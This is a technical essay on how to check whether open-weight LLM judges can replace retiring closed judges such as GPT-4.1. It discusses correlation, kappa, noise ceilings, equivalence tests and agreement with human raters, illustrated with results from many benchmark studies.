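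Here v is the ratio of the two judges' standard deviations, and u is the difference between their averages divided by the square root of the product of those standard deviations. When the averages and standard deviations match, C_b is 1 and the coefficient equals r. The coefficient is 0.91 for the harsh substitute and 0.90 for the erratic one, so it penalises both kinds of error but does not distinguish between them.

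The verbal labels for these numbers also vary. On a scale reproduced in the manual for MedCalc, another statistics program, a concordance below 0.90 counts as poor. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how well LLM judges match people, describes an r of 0.80 as very strong.

Another option is an intraclass correlation, which has one version for absolute agreement and one for consistency. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make charts, specifies absolute agreement because r shows only a linear association, but its formula is the one for consistency, which ignores the difference between the judges' averages. That formula would give the harsh substitute a 1, as r does, whereas the absolute-agreement formula gives 0.92.

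| Measure | Harsh | Erratic | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 1 | 0.90 | Adding a constant to one judge's scores, or multiplying them by a positive constant |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 | 0.87 | Any change that keeps the order and the ties |
| Kendall's τ_b | 1 | 0.72 | Any change that keeps the order and the ties |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% | Making a wrong score more wrong |
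| Kappa on pass or fail | 0.6 | 0.6 | Any change that does not cross the pass mark |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.91 | 0.90 | Shifting or rescaling both judges' scores in the same way |

A real judge tested in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning, resembles the erratic substitute. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's grades for 45 exam solutions with the average grades of human reviewers. The judge's average grade was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' on a 100-point scale, but its grade for a typical solution was off by 10.8 points. Its r was 0.76, and its kappa on pass or fail was 0.60. Nagl and colleagues report all of these figures because each can reveal a problem that the others don't.

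### A wide spread of quality

Correlation depends on which responses are in the test. Bland and Altman's r was 0.94 for the whole group, but 0.88 for people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those above. The meters were no less accurate within each subgroup, but the true differences between people were smaller, so the same errors lowered the correlation more.

The effect is much larger for the erratic substitute. Its r is 0.90 on all ten responses but only 0.42 on the five that the original scored 7 or higher, although every score is still exactly one point off. A correlation measured on a mixture of terrible and excellent responses is therefore weak evidence of how well a substitute will compare several excellent chatbots.

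*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) recounts that in machine translation, the correlation between leading automatic metrics and human judgments was as high as 0.9 across a large group of systems, but sometimes negative among the best four. Even one extreme item can inflate Pearson's r. In a made-up example, Deutsch and colleagues added a single point far from the rest, and r rose to almost 0.99, while Kendall's τ was 0.82.

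This also makes it hard to compare correlations between studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which the correlation between a judge and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. Some of those judges are surely better than others, but the studies also used different tasks, and ten reported Pearson's r while three reported Spearman's ρ. Researchers can make correlations easier to interpret by also reporting the spread of the scores and the average error in points, which is 1 for the erratic substitute on any subset.

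### Pooling several systems

When a test set contains responses from several systems, pooling them can create a correlation that exists within none of them. Suppose a strong and a weak chatbot each answer four questions:

| | Original's scores | Substitute's scores | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong chatbot | 8, 9, 8, 9 | 8, 8, 9, 9 | 0 |
| Weak chatbot | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0 |
| All eight responses | | | 0.97 |

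The substitute can tell the strong chatbot from the weak one, but its scores are no help in finding the better answers from either.

Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, found this pattern in about 56,000 translations from ten systems. An LLM judge checked whether each translation kept the speaker's meaning, tone and politeness, and the researchers compared the results with four existing quality metrics. Across all systems, Spearman's ρ was between 0.30 and 0.53, depending on the metric, but within each of the two strongest systems it was close to zero. The metrics could help identify the output of a weak system but were almost useless for finding the remaining failures of a strong one.

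The remedy is to calculate the correlation separately for each system and average the results. Deutsch and colleagues also describe grouping by item, which tests whether a metric can pick the best of several translations of the same sentence. A pooled figure is acceptable if the substitute judge only has to separate strong systems from weak ones, but researchers should not present it as evidence about individual responses.

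### Ties

LLM judges often score on short scales, so many responses tie, and rank coefficients handle ties badly. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six items that a human scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which keeps all the ties and reverses only the last pair. A second metric scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which breaks the ties among the first four items. The first metric gets one of the 15 pairs wrong and the second gets six wrong. Yet their τ_b values are almost the same, 0.78 and 0.77, and three versions of τ designed for machine translation research give the second metric a perfect 1.

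Deutsch and colleagues propose scoring a metric by the share of pairs it orders correctly or correctly ties. This gives 0.93 for the metric with one error and 0.60 for the metric with six. The measure is itself biased against metrics that report fine decimals, because they almost never produce a tie. Deutsch and colleagues correct for this by treating small differences as ties and choosing the cutoff that gives the best result.

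If a judge gives every response the same score, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. This happened in *BenGER*, where GPT-5.4 mini gave all 15 AI-written solutions the same score on some grading criteria. When researchers average correlations over many small groups, they usually drop the undefined ones. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can reward a worse metric. They rounded one metric's scores into a few broad bands, which tied all the scores in the groups that were hardest to rank. Dropping those groups raised the average correlation considerably.

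Because of ties, the way researchers combine repeated scores can also change the correlation. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Sonnet rate the relevance of each summary 20 times on a five-point scale. For summaries whose three human ratings were identical, Spearman's ρ between Claude's ratings and the human ratings was 0.49 using the median of Claude's ratings and 0.60 using the mean. The human ratings were the same in both calculations, but the mean produced finer scores and fewer ties.

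### Rare labels

Kappa can be low even when two judges almost always agree, if one of the labels is rare. Suppose two judges check 100 answers for dangerous advice and disagree on six, with each flagging three that the other does not. If each flags 50 answers, they agree on 94% and kappa is 0.88. If each flags only five, they still agree on 94%, but kappa is 0.37, because two judges who rarely flag anything would agree on about 90% by chance.

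Elangovan and colleagues report a case from MT-Bench. In 26 comparisons between the chatbots Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, the human raters were unanimous, and they preferred GPT-3.5 in 24. Claude 3 Sonnet preferred GPT-3.5 every time. It agreed with the humans in 92% of the comparisons, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for any number of raters, was −0.04. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement is the same however common each label is, was 0.85.

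Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Elangovan and colleagues argue that if the aim is to learn which chatbot is better and the winner is clear, the rare exceptions may not matter, and a low kappa is misleading. When judges are screening for dangerous advice, the rare label matters most. The two judges with a kappa of 0.37 each flagged five answers but agreed on only two of them, which reporting 94% agreement would hide.

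### Noisy human labels

*Beyond correlation* mainly argues that disagreement between people can make a judge look better than it is. In one of its tests, five people labeled each pair of sentences by whether one follows from the other. The researchers measured agreement by Krippendorff's α (alpha), which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Alpha was 0.70 between the people and 0.72 between their majority label and Claude 3 Sonnet, so Claude seemed to agree with people as well as they agreed with each other.

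They then split the items by how much the people had agreed. On the items with the most disagreement, α was 0.04 between people and 0.37 between Claude and the human majority. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, it was 1.00 between people and 0.83 between Claude and the human majority. The 1.00 is guaranteed because these items were chosen for full agreement. The 0.83 shows that Claude made mistakes on questions that people found clear, which can't be seen from the overall figure of 0.72.

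Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for clear and disputed items, using more than one kind of coefficient, and plotting the scores. The case for plotting is strong. Mistral Large 2, another of their judges, had an α of 0.49 for the coherence of summaries, which could reflect many kinds of disagreement. A chart of its ratings showed that it never gave a 1 and rarely gave a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

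### Sampling error

A correlation from a small test set is only an estimate of what a larger one would give. The usual way to calculate its margin of error is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 so that the errors become roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The 95% interval for Fisher's z is z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of items. For an r of 0.88 from 100 items, z is 1.376 and the margin is 0.199. Converting back gives an interval for r of about 0.83 to 0.92. A substitute judge with an r of 0.85 on another set of 100 items could easily be just as good.

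The interval is much wider with fewer items. The r of 0.76 in *BenGER*, from 45 solutions, has an interval of about 0.60 to 0.86. That interval is probably still too narrow, because the formula assumes independent items and the 45 solutions answer only 15 exam tasks. The first Prometheus judge's correlation of 0.897 with human raters, also from 45 answers, has an interval of about 0.82 to 0.94, which includes GPT-4's 0.882.

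To compare two substitutes on the same responses, researchers can instead use a bootstrap. They repeatedly sample the responses at random with replacement and calculate the difference between the two correlations each time. This accounts for both judges having scored the same easy and difficult items. If several responses answer the same question, researchers should sample questions instead, keeping all the responses to each question together.

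More items narrow the interval but don't fix the other problems. Haznitrama and Oh's pooled correlation for one metric, CometKiwi, was 0.321, with an interval of 0.314 to 0.329. The estimate was precise, but it mostly reflected the difference between strong and weak translation systems.

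## Agreement with the original judge

The most direct way to defend a substitute is to show that its scores match the closed judge's. Researchers who do this treat the closed judge as the ground truth and count every disagreement as an error by the substitute, so their results are evidence only of how closely the substitute reproduces the closed judge's scores.

### GPT-4o as the ground truth

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried this in *EXPERTLONGBENCH* on writing that experts do for a living, such as summarising a court case from its filings or turning a consultation into a clinical note. Their benchmark has 1,050 samples across 11 tasks, each with a human-written reference. For every task, experts designed or checked a list of what the text has to cover. The list for a legal summary has 26 items, including the remedy the plaintiff asked for.

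To score a system, the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B first extracts what the system's text says about each item. GPT-4o had already done the same for most of the reference texts. GPT-4o then acts as the judge. For each item, it answers yes or no to whether the system's extract contains the content of the reference extract, and vice versa. The item counts as accurate if both answers are yes. In one of the prompt's examples, a system lists the dates of a court's decrees but leaves out two of them, so the correct answer is no.

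Ruan and colleagues wanted to replace GPT-4o because of cost, data privacy and the risk of unannounced updates. They had other models repeat the comparison step and correlated the resulting accuracy scores with GPT-4o's. The best single substitute was Qwen2.5-72B, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.88. The table shows results for ten of the tasks and includes a majority vote of three small models.

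| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Qwen2.5 7B | Vote of small models | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal case summaries | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Legal statements of fact | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Materials synthesis | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Assessing teaching | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Clinical notes | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
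| Molecule descriptions | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Protein descriptions | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Company sustainability reports | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Cybersecurity risks | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The average of 0.88 combines near-perfect agreement on molecules and proteins with much weaker agreement on legal texts. Without the molecule and protein tasks, it would be about 0.85. Across all the judges and combinations that Ruan and colleagues tried, agreement was lowest on legal statements of fact (0.43), followed by legal summaries (0.70) and medical diagnosis (0.71). The average is therefore of little use to a law school that wants to replace GPT-4o.

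Ruan and colleagues link low agreement to difficulty, because the tasks on which systems scored worst also tended to have the lowest correlations. Protein descriptions are a clear exception. The systems got only 6% to 10% of those items right, yet most judges agreed with GPT-4o almost perfectly. Text length probably explains part of this difference. A reference statement of fact averages more than 5,000 tokens and 41 items, while a protein description has about 270 tokens and five items.

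They recommend larger judges for the two legal tasks. The table supports this for statements of fact, where Qwen2.5-72B agreed with GPT-4o far more than the small models did. On legal summaries, however, Mistral Nemo agreed with GPT-4o slightly more than a model six times its size did.

The benefit of voting is also uncertain. The vote's average of 0.82 is only slightly above Mistral Nemo's 0.80, and on medical diagnosis the vote did worse than Llama alone. Ruan and colleagues also list the pool's members as the three small models in the table in one passage, but in another they replace Qwen2.5 7B with Mistral Large, which scored 0.83 by itself. If the second list is correct, the vote did worse than its best member. Averaging the scores of three large open models gave 0.883, compared with 0.876 for Qwen2.5-72B alone, a tiny gain for three times as many judge calls.

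Ruan and colleagues justify treating GPT-4o as the ground truth by citing its strong performance in these fields. On their own benchmark, GPT-4o's average F1, which combines precision and recall, was only 26.5 out of 100. This doesn't make it a bad judge, since comparing two short extracts is much easier than writing a legal brief. To support using GPT-4o as the only judge, they report its agreement with Gemini 2.0 Flash on four tasks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.89, but this doesn't show that either model agrees with experts. Strong closed models also don't all agree with each other. When the researchers tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet for checking the extracted checklists, it approved most of what it was given.

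GPT-4o was also one of the 11 systems evaluated. It came first on accuracy, with 23.9% against 23.6% for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Even a slight preference for its own writing could account for this lead. If GPT-4o had such a preference, a substitute judge that shared it would correlate more closely with GPT-4o than one that did not.

### Tool calls and hidden states

Two studies from 2026 make similar comparisons with newer judges. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voice assistants call the right software function with the right details, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. It then tried open-weight Qwen3 models of different sizes as judges, so that companies could evaluate assistants without sending customer data to an outside provider. Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters agreed with the closed judges on about 80% of verdicts,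 and the 32-billion-parameter model agreed on more than 85%.

These percentages include agreement by chance. If each judge accepted three quarters of the calls, 80% agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.47. It is also unclear which closed judge the substitute should match. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed significantly in how they scored one of the assistants. When two experts reviewed 200 of the disagreements, they preferred Gemini's verdict in 52% of cases and GPT-5's in 48%. A substitute that agreed more often with one judge on these cases would agree less often with the other, with no clear gain in accuracy.

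*Faithful Activation Verbalization* chose Qwen3-32B as a judge partly because the model's scores agreed with those of GPT-4.1 mini. Both models scored 2,000 answers about 1,000 texts on a scale from 0 to 4. The Spearman correlation between their scores was 0.878 overall, and it was similar for questions about a text's general meaning (0.888) and questions about a detail (0.867).

The study calls the three of its five judges that agreed most closely "stronger". The newer open-weight Qwen3.8-27B was not among them, but in a Japanese medical benchmark described below, it agreed with physicians at least as well as any closed model tested. The tasks are very different, so both results can be right, but a judge that disagrees with the others is not necessarily weaker.

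### Re-graded benchmarks

Re-grading old answers is urgent because the original judges will soon be shut down. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 about a month later. The medical benchmark HealthBench depends on GPT-4.1, and *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 is also the official judge for the leaderboard of LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark, which has 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria.

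Some of the necessary work on HealthBench has been done. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same answers to mental health questions, using the original prompt word for word. But all three judges are closed, and they ran at temperature 0 instead of the default 0.5, so even GPT-4.1 was not set up exactly as the original judge. Adding an open-weight model to such a panel before 14 January would take little extra work and would measure its fidelity to GPT-4.1. Published comparisons of that kind are hard to find.

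*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge without trying to reproduce its verdicts. The study adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, for example by changing emergency numbers and drug names. It compared nine judge configurations with physicians' verdicts and chose the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-4.1 was not among the nine, so the study doesn't show whether Qwen would reproduce GPT-4.1's scores.

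Replacement judges agree best with the original when they only have to match an answer to a reference. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web-browsing agents, had three other judges, two of them open-weight, re-score 3,384 saved responses. The questions had short, unambiguous answers, and every judge agreed with the original verdicts more than 98.7% of the time. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested judges on 24 open-ended exam questions. When the prompt included the official answer and rubric, replacing the whole panel of judges with its cheapest members changed scores by 0.019 on average. Without the answer and rubric, the judges became unreliable. The comparison step in ExpertLongBench is also largely a matching task, so its correlations are probably weak evidence about judges that have no reference.

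When a verdict takes more interpretation, the choice of judge can change the result. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, re-graded 500 saved answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had originally judged. GPT-5 changed 129 verdicts in the systems' favor and 20 against them, and GPT-4.1 mini changed 195 in their favor and 16 against. On one of the main measures, the best system led by 16.2 points with GPT-5 as the judge and by 4.1 points with GPT-4.1 mini. Substitutes that perfectly copied these two judges would therefore support quite different claims about the best system.

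A small check can also overstate fidelity. *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a study of what assistants leave out for users who like short answers, tested two candidate judges against the closed GPT-6.1 Terra. Each matched Terra's verdict on 91% of 80 items. In the full study, the two candidates agreed with each other on only 82% of 39,195 items.

These figures are barely compatible. With only two possible verdicts, two judges who both disagree with Terra on an item must agree with each other. If each disagreed with Terra on 9% of all items, they could disagree with each other on 18% only if they never differed from Terra on the same item. More likely, the 91% was too high for at least one of them. With 80 items, the 95% interval around 91% runs from about 83% to 96%, and when the researchers repeated the check, agreement varied between 88% and 95%.

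### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect substitute would not have a correlation of 1 with a judge that changes its own scores from run to run. The highest correlation that this randomness allows is the noise ceiling. To calculate it, one can think of each score as the judge's typical score for that answer plus a random error. The random errors increase the spread of each judge's scores but do not make the two judges' scores rise and fall together. In Pearson's formula, they therefore increase the denominator and leave the numerator the same on average, which lowers r:

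r_observed = r_typical · √(ρ₁ · ρ₂)

Here r_typical is the correlation between the two judges' typical scores, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their self-consistencies. A judge's self-consistency is the correlation between its scores from two runs on the same answers. Statisticians call the reduction attenuation.

Suppose the original judge has a self-consistency of 0.90 and the substitute 0.95. Even if their typical scores matched perfectly, the observed correlation would be only √(0.90 × 0.95), or about 0.92. If the observed correlation is 0.88, dividing it by this maximum gives an estimated correlation of about 0.95 between their typical scores.

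Correcting for noise changes little when noise is not the main reason the correlation is low. For the first Prometheus judge, correcting for GPT-4's randomness raises the correlation with GPT-4 on MT-Bench questions only from 0.473 to 0.485.

Recent closed judges can be noisy too. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) used GPT-5.5 as a judge, and up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs. The judge's agreement with itself was 0.81 on Scott's π, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is close to the correlation between the two runs, so even a perfectly consistent substitute could reach a correlation of only about √0.81, or 0.90, with the judge.

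GPT-4.1's HealthBench grades also vary between runs. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to test whether HealthBench scores fall when answers contain various types of error, then repeated the grading on another day. Kendall's τ_b between the two rankings of the error types was 0.81. A substitute as noisy as GPT-4.1 could not be expected to agree more closely than that with a single GPT-4.1 run.

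The open-weight judge's verdicts are noisy too. When Hisada and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B grade the same answers against the same criteria again at temperature 0.7, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. They used this as a baseline for the effect of rewording the criteria, which changed 17.7% of verdicts, well beyond the noise. Researchers can test a new judge in the same way, by comparing how often its verdicts differ from the original judge's with how often the original judge's own verdicts change on a second run.

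The self-consistency and the correlation must be computed on the same kind of score. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, gives an average kappa of 0.43 between pairs of experts and calls this the ceiling for a judge, but its chosen judge, GPT-5.6, scored 0.54 against the expert panel. The 0.43 was not a real ceiling, because a panel's combined verdict is usually steadier than one expert's. A judge can therefore agree with the panel better than two experts agree with each other.

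Averaging several runs raises the ceiling. If one run has a self-consistency of ρ, the average of k runs has a self-consistency of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Averaging four runs of the original judge in the example would raise its self-consistency from 0.90 to 0.97 and the ceiling from 0.92 to 0.96. This makes any real difference between the judges easier to see, but researchers can do it only while the original judge is available.

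The correction applies only to random variation. A judge that always gives long answers an extra point may be perfectly self-consistent, and the formula will not adjust for the disagreement this bias causes between that judge and a substitute. The corrected figure also applies to typical scores, whereas most published scores come from a single run and contain all of its noise.

### Testing for equivalence

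Researchers sometimes make the mistake of treating two judges as interchangeable because they found no significant difference between them. The sample may have been too small to detect one. In the tool-calling study, for example, the experts split 52–48 over 200 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 45% to 59% for the share that favored Gemini. The study found no clear preference, but its result is consistent with the experts favoring Gemini by almost three to two.

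An equivalence test assumes that the two judges differ by a meaningful amount until the data show otherwise. Before looking at the results, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then calculate the average difference between the two judges' scores and its 90% confidence interval. If the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin, the judges count as equivalent for the researchers' purpose. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the substitute is too harsh and the other that it is too generous. A small sample makes the test harder to pass because it widens the interval.

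Hisada and colleagues used a one-sided version, the non-inferiority test, which checks only whether one judge is worse than another by more than a chosen margin. They measured each judge's agreement with physicians by balanced F1 and set the margin at 0.03 in advance. A judge passed if the 95% interval for its difference from the best candidate was entirely above −0.03.

| Judge | Difference from Qwen3.8-27B | 95% interval | Passed |
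|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.001 | −0.024 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | −0.005 | −0.026 to 0.016 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | −0.027 | −0.050 to −0.006 | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.056 | −0.086 to −0.026 | No |

With a margin of 0.02, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini would have failed as well, even though neither differs significantly from Qwen3.8-27B. To test fidelity instead, researchers would compare the substitute's scores directly with the original judge's and use a margin on both sides.

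Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before comparing the judges, because otherwise they could choose one that gives the answer they want. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of laboratory procedures, had Claude Opus 5 re-grade 20 tasks that Terra had graded. Scores rose by an average of 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 0.038 to 0.078. The judges would count as equivalent with a margin of 0.10 and as clearly different with a margin of 0.03, while a margin of 0.05 would leave the question open. For a leaderboard, a sensible margin depends on the smallest gap between systems that people want to interpret.

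An equivalence test on averages is enough for someone who only reports averages. Anyone who uses the verdicts on individual answers needs a separate test, with its own margin, for item-level agreement.

### What to save before the shutdown

Once only the original judge's saved verdicts remain, researchers can still measure how closely a replacement agrees with it on the old answers, but they have to assume that the agreement carries over to new systems.

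*BenchBench-Protocol* gives a reason to doubt that. Claude Opus 5 scored every system higher than Terra did, but the difference varied. It was 0.025 for GLM 5.2, one of the weakest systems, and 0.073 for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest. The largest difference, 0.106, was for Claude Opus 5's own answers. A correction based only on the weaker systems would have been too small for the stronger ones, and new systems are usually stronger.

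Training a system on one judge's scores can also change how closely that judge agrees with another. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Qwen3-32B provided most of the reward signal used to train the system it later scored. This training pushes the system towards whatever Qwen3-32B rewards, including any quirks that GPT-4.1 mini does not share. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 mini for some of their final tests. This is a useful check, but nobody can repeat it on later versions of the system once GPT-4.1 mini is no longer available.

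The best preparation is to have both judges score the same outputs while the original is still running. OpenAI similarly advises customers moving to a new model to run representative requests on both models and compare the results. For a benchmark, the outputs should include some from weak systems and some from the newest and strongest available. Researchers can then choose or tune the substitute on outputs from the older systems and test it on outputs from the newest, which stand in for future systems. This test is imperfect, but it is much closer to the real problem than a random split of the same outputs.

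The original judge should score at least part of the set several times, because nobody can estimate its self-consistency later. For pairwise benchmarks, it should also score each pair in both orders. A few hundred outputs with repeated scores would be enough to calculate a noise ceiling and run a rough equivalence test.

The researchers should save everything the judge received and returned, including the question, the answer, any reference or rubric, the full prompt, the exact model snapshot, the decoding settings, the parser, the raw reply and any probabilities the benchmark uses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) is a good example. It released all 14,882 of its judge calls with model identifiers, random seeds and raw outputs. The researchers should also keep copies outside the provider's platform, because platform tools can shut down before the models do. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation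 dashboard and stored prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026, earlier than many of the models that people evaluated or prompted with them.

Saved outputs are also useful if the original judge was wrong. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), the original judge penalised AI agents for reporting their teammates' mistakes. Because the outputs still existed, the researchers could re-score all 1,832 with three new judges, including an open-weight Qwen3 model.

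The re-grading also needs checking. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) re-graded saved runs from τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents, with newer versions of its grading code. In one part of the benchmark, four scores fell by 59 to 82 points with no error message. An LLM judge can also fail without an error message if a saved file lacks part of the original prompt. Researchers should re-grade some of the saved outputs with the original judge before it shuts down, and confirm that the scores match apart from the usual noise.

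If nobody scored the same outputs with both judges while both were available, it is safer to keep the old and new scores separate. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual leaderboard, gives each panel of judges a version number. It keeps the scores of retired models under the panel that produced them, and compares systems only within a version.

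## Agreement with human raters

A substitute that often disagrees with the original judge may still be the better of the two, and only a comparison with people can show whether it is. For this comparison, researchers draw a sample of outputs, ask several people to rate them, run the substitute on the same outputs and calculate a correlation coefficient. The result depends so much on the choice of outputs and raters that a correlation of 0.85 "with humans" means little by itself.

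### Items, raters and yardsticks

*Judge's Verdict*, a study by Nvidia researchers, collected human ratings of 1,994 answers from question-answering systems. The questions came in roughly equal shares from six datasets, ranging from reading comprehension to technical support and company filings. Four models wrote the answers, given either the correct source text, passages from a search, or only the question. The answers therefore varied widely in quality, which tends to raise correlations. Three trained annotators compared each answer with a reference answer and rated it 0, 0.5 or 1. To qualify, annotators had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks.

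Averaging more raters raises the noise ceiling, just as averaging more runs of a judge does. Suppose any two raters' scores correlate at 0.5. A judge that perfectly captured what the raters have in common could reach a correlation of 0.71 with a single rater, 0.87 with the average of three and 0.95 with the average of ten. A fair test compares how well the judge and one person each agree with the same group of other people.

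In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human annotators and found that, on graded scales, every model correlated more closely with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features that language models also pick up. If the pattern holds for medical or legal writing, checking a judge against crowd workers will overstate how well it agrees with doctors or lawyers.

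Researchers usually combine the ratings into one number or label per item, which hides how much the raters disagreed. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3, so a judge that gives a 3 seems equally right about both items. A majority vote likewise gives a 2–1 split the same label as a unanimous decision.

Disputed items made Claude look better in the study by Elangovan and colleagues, and they can do the same for a judge that labels items at random. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no label, any third label has to match one of them. In a simulation with many such items, the random judge seemed to agree with the simulated humans better than they agreed with each other. Readers can't check for this when researchers publish only the majority labels.

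### Fifty-four judges on one task

*Judge's Verdict* ran 54 LLM judges on its 1,994 answers and tested them in two steps. A judge passed the first step if its scores had a Pearson's r of at least 0.80 with the average of the three human ratings. For the second step, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa between the judge and each annotator, averaged the three results and compared them with the kappas between human annotators, which averaged 0.801:

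z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

Here μ_human and σ_human are the mean and standard deviation of the human kappas. A judge passed if its kappa was less than one standard deviation below the human mean. The second step is meant to catch judges that are consistently too harsh or too generous, which r does not detect.

Thirty-six judges passed the first step, and 27 passed both. These nine passed the first and failed the second:

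| Judge | Type | r | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Open | 0.823 | 0.754 |
| Qwen3 4B | Open | 0.818 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.818 | 0.728 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Closed | 0.813 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 0.811 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 Chat | Closed | 0.809 | 0.720 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 0.804 | 0.709 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.802 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 0.800 | 0.730 |

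The study concludes that correlation alone is not enough to validate a judge. This is true in principle, but these results are weak evidence for it. All nine judges that failed the second step had only just passed the first, and every judge that passed both had an r of at least 0.826. A correlation cutoff of 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges without calculating kappa. None of the 54 judges had both a very high correlation and poor agreement.

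The z-scores are also harder to interpret than the kappas. They rest on very little data. Three annotators form only three pairs, so σ_human is the standard deviation of three numbers. The study also recalculates the human baseline for each judge, so judges with similar kappas can get different z-scores. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had almost the same kappa, but their z-scores were −1.55 and −2.73.

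Of the 43 open judges, 22 passed both steps, as did 5 of the 11 closed ones, about half of each group. Those shares depend heavily on which models the researchers included, since the open group contained several with 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the best results are more informative. The four judges with the highest z-scores were all open: Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Bagel 34B. Their kappas of 0.804 to 0.813 were slightly above the average between human raters. GPT-4.1, the original judge of HealthBench, had 0.792, and GPT-4, the original judge of MT-Bench, had 0.723.

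On this task, replacing GPT-4 with Llama 3 70B would have brought the scores closer to human ratings, and some of the lost agreement with GPT-4 would have been an improvement. The study calls the top four judges "super-consistent" and leaves open whether they are more reliable than individual people or miss subtleties over which people reasonably disagree. Mixtral 8x22B had written some of the answers it graded, and every judge had a reference answer, which makes agreement easier.

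JailbreakBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, chose the open-weight Llama 3 70B as its judge after both Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 agreed with more than 90% of expert labels.

### Twenty datasets

Bavaresco and colleagues looked at a much wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 existing datasets containing more than 70,000 human-rated items in total. Where possible, they gave the models the same instructions as the human annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categories and Spearman's ρ for graded scores. The table shows some results for GPT-4o and two large open models. The last column gives the agreement between individual annotators and the combined human rating, where available.

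| What the judges rated | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | κ | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 | |
| Factual consistency of summaries | κ | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Acceptability of sentences | κ | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.54 | |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | κ | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.16 | 0.27 |
| Reasoning on math problems | ρ | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | |
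| Recipes | ρ | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| News summaries | ρ | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.54 | |
| English–German translation (2020) | ρ | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Average of all categorical datasets | κ | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | |
| Average of all graded datasets | ρ | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | |

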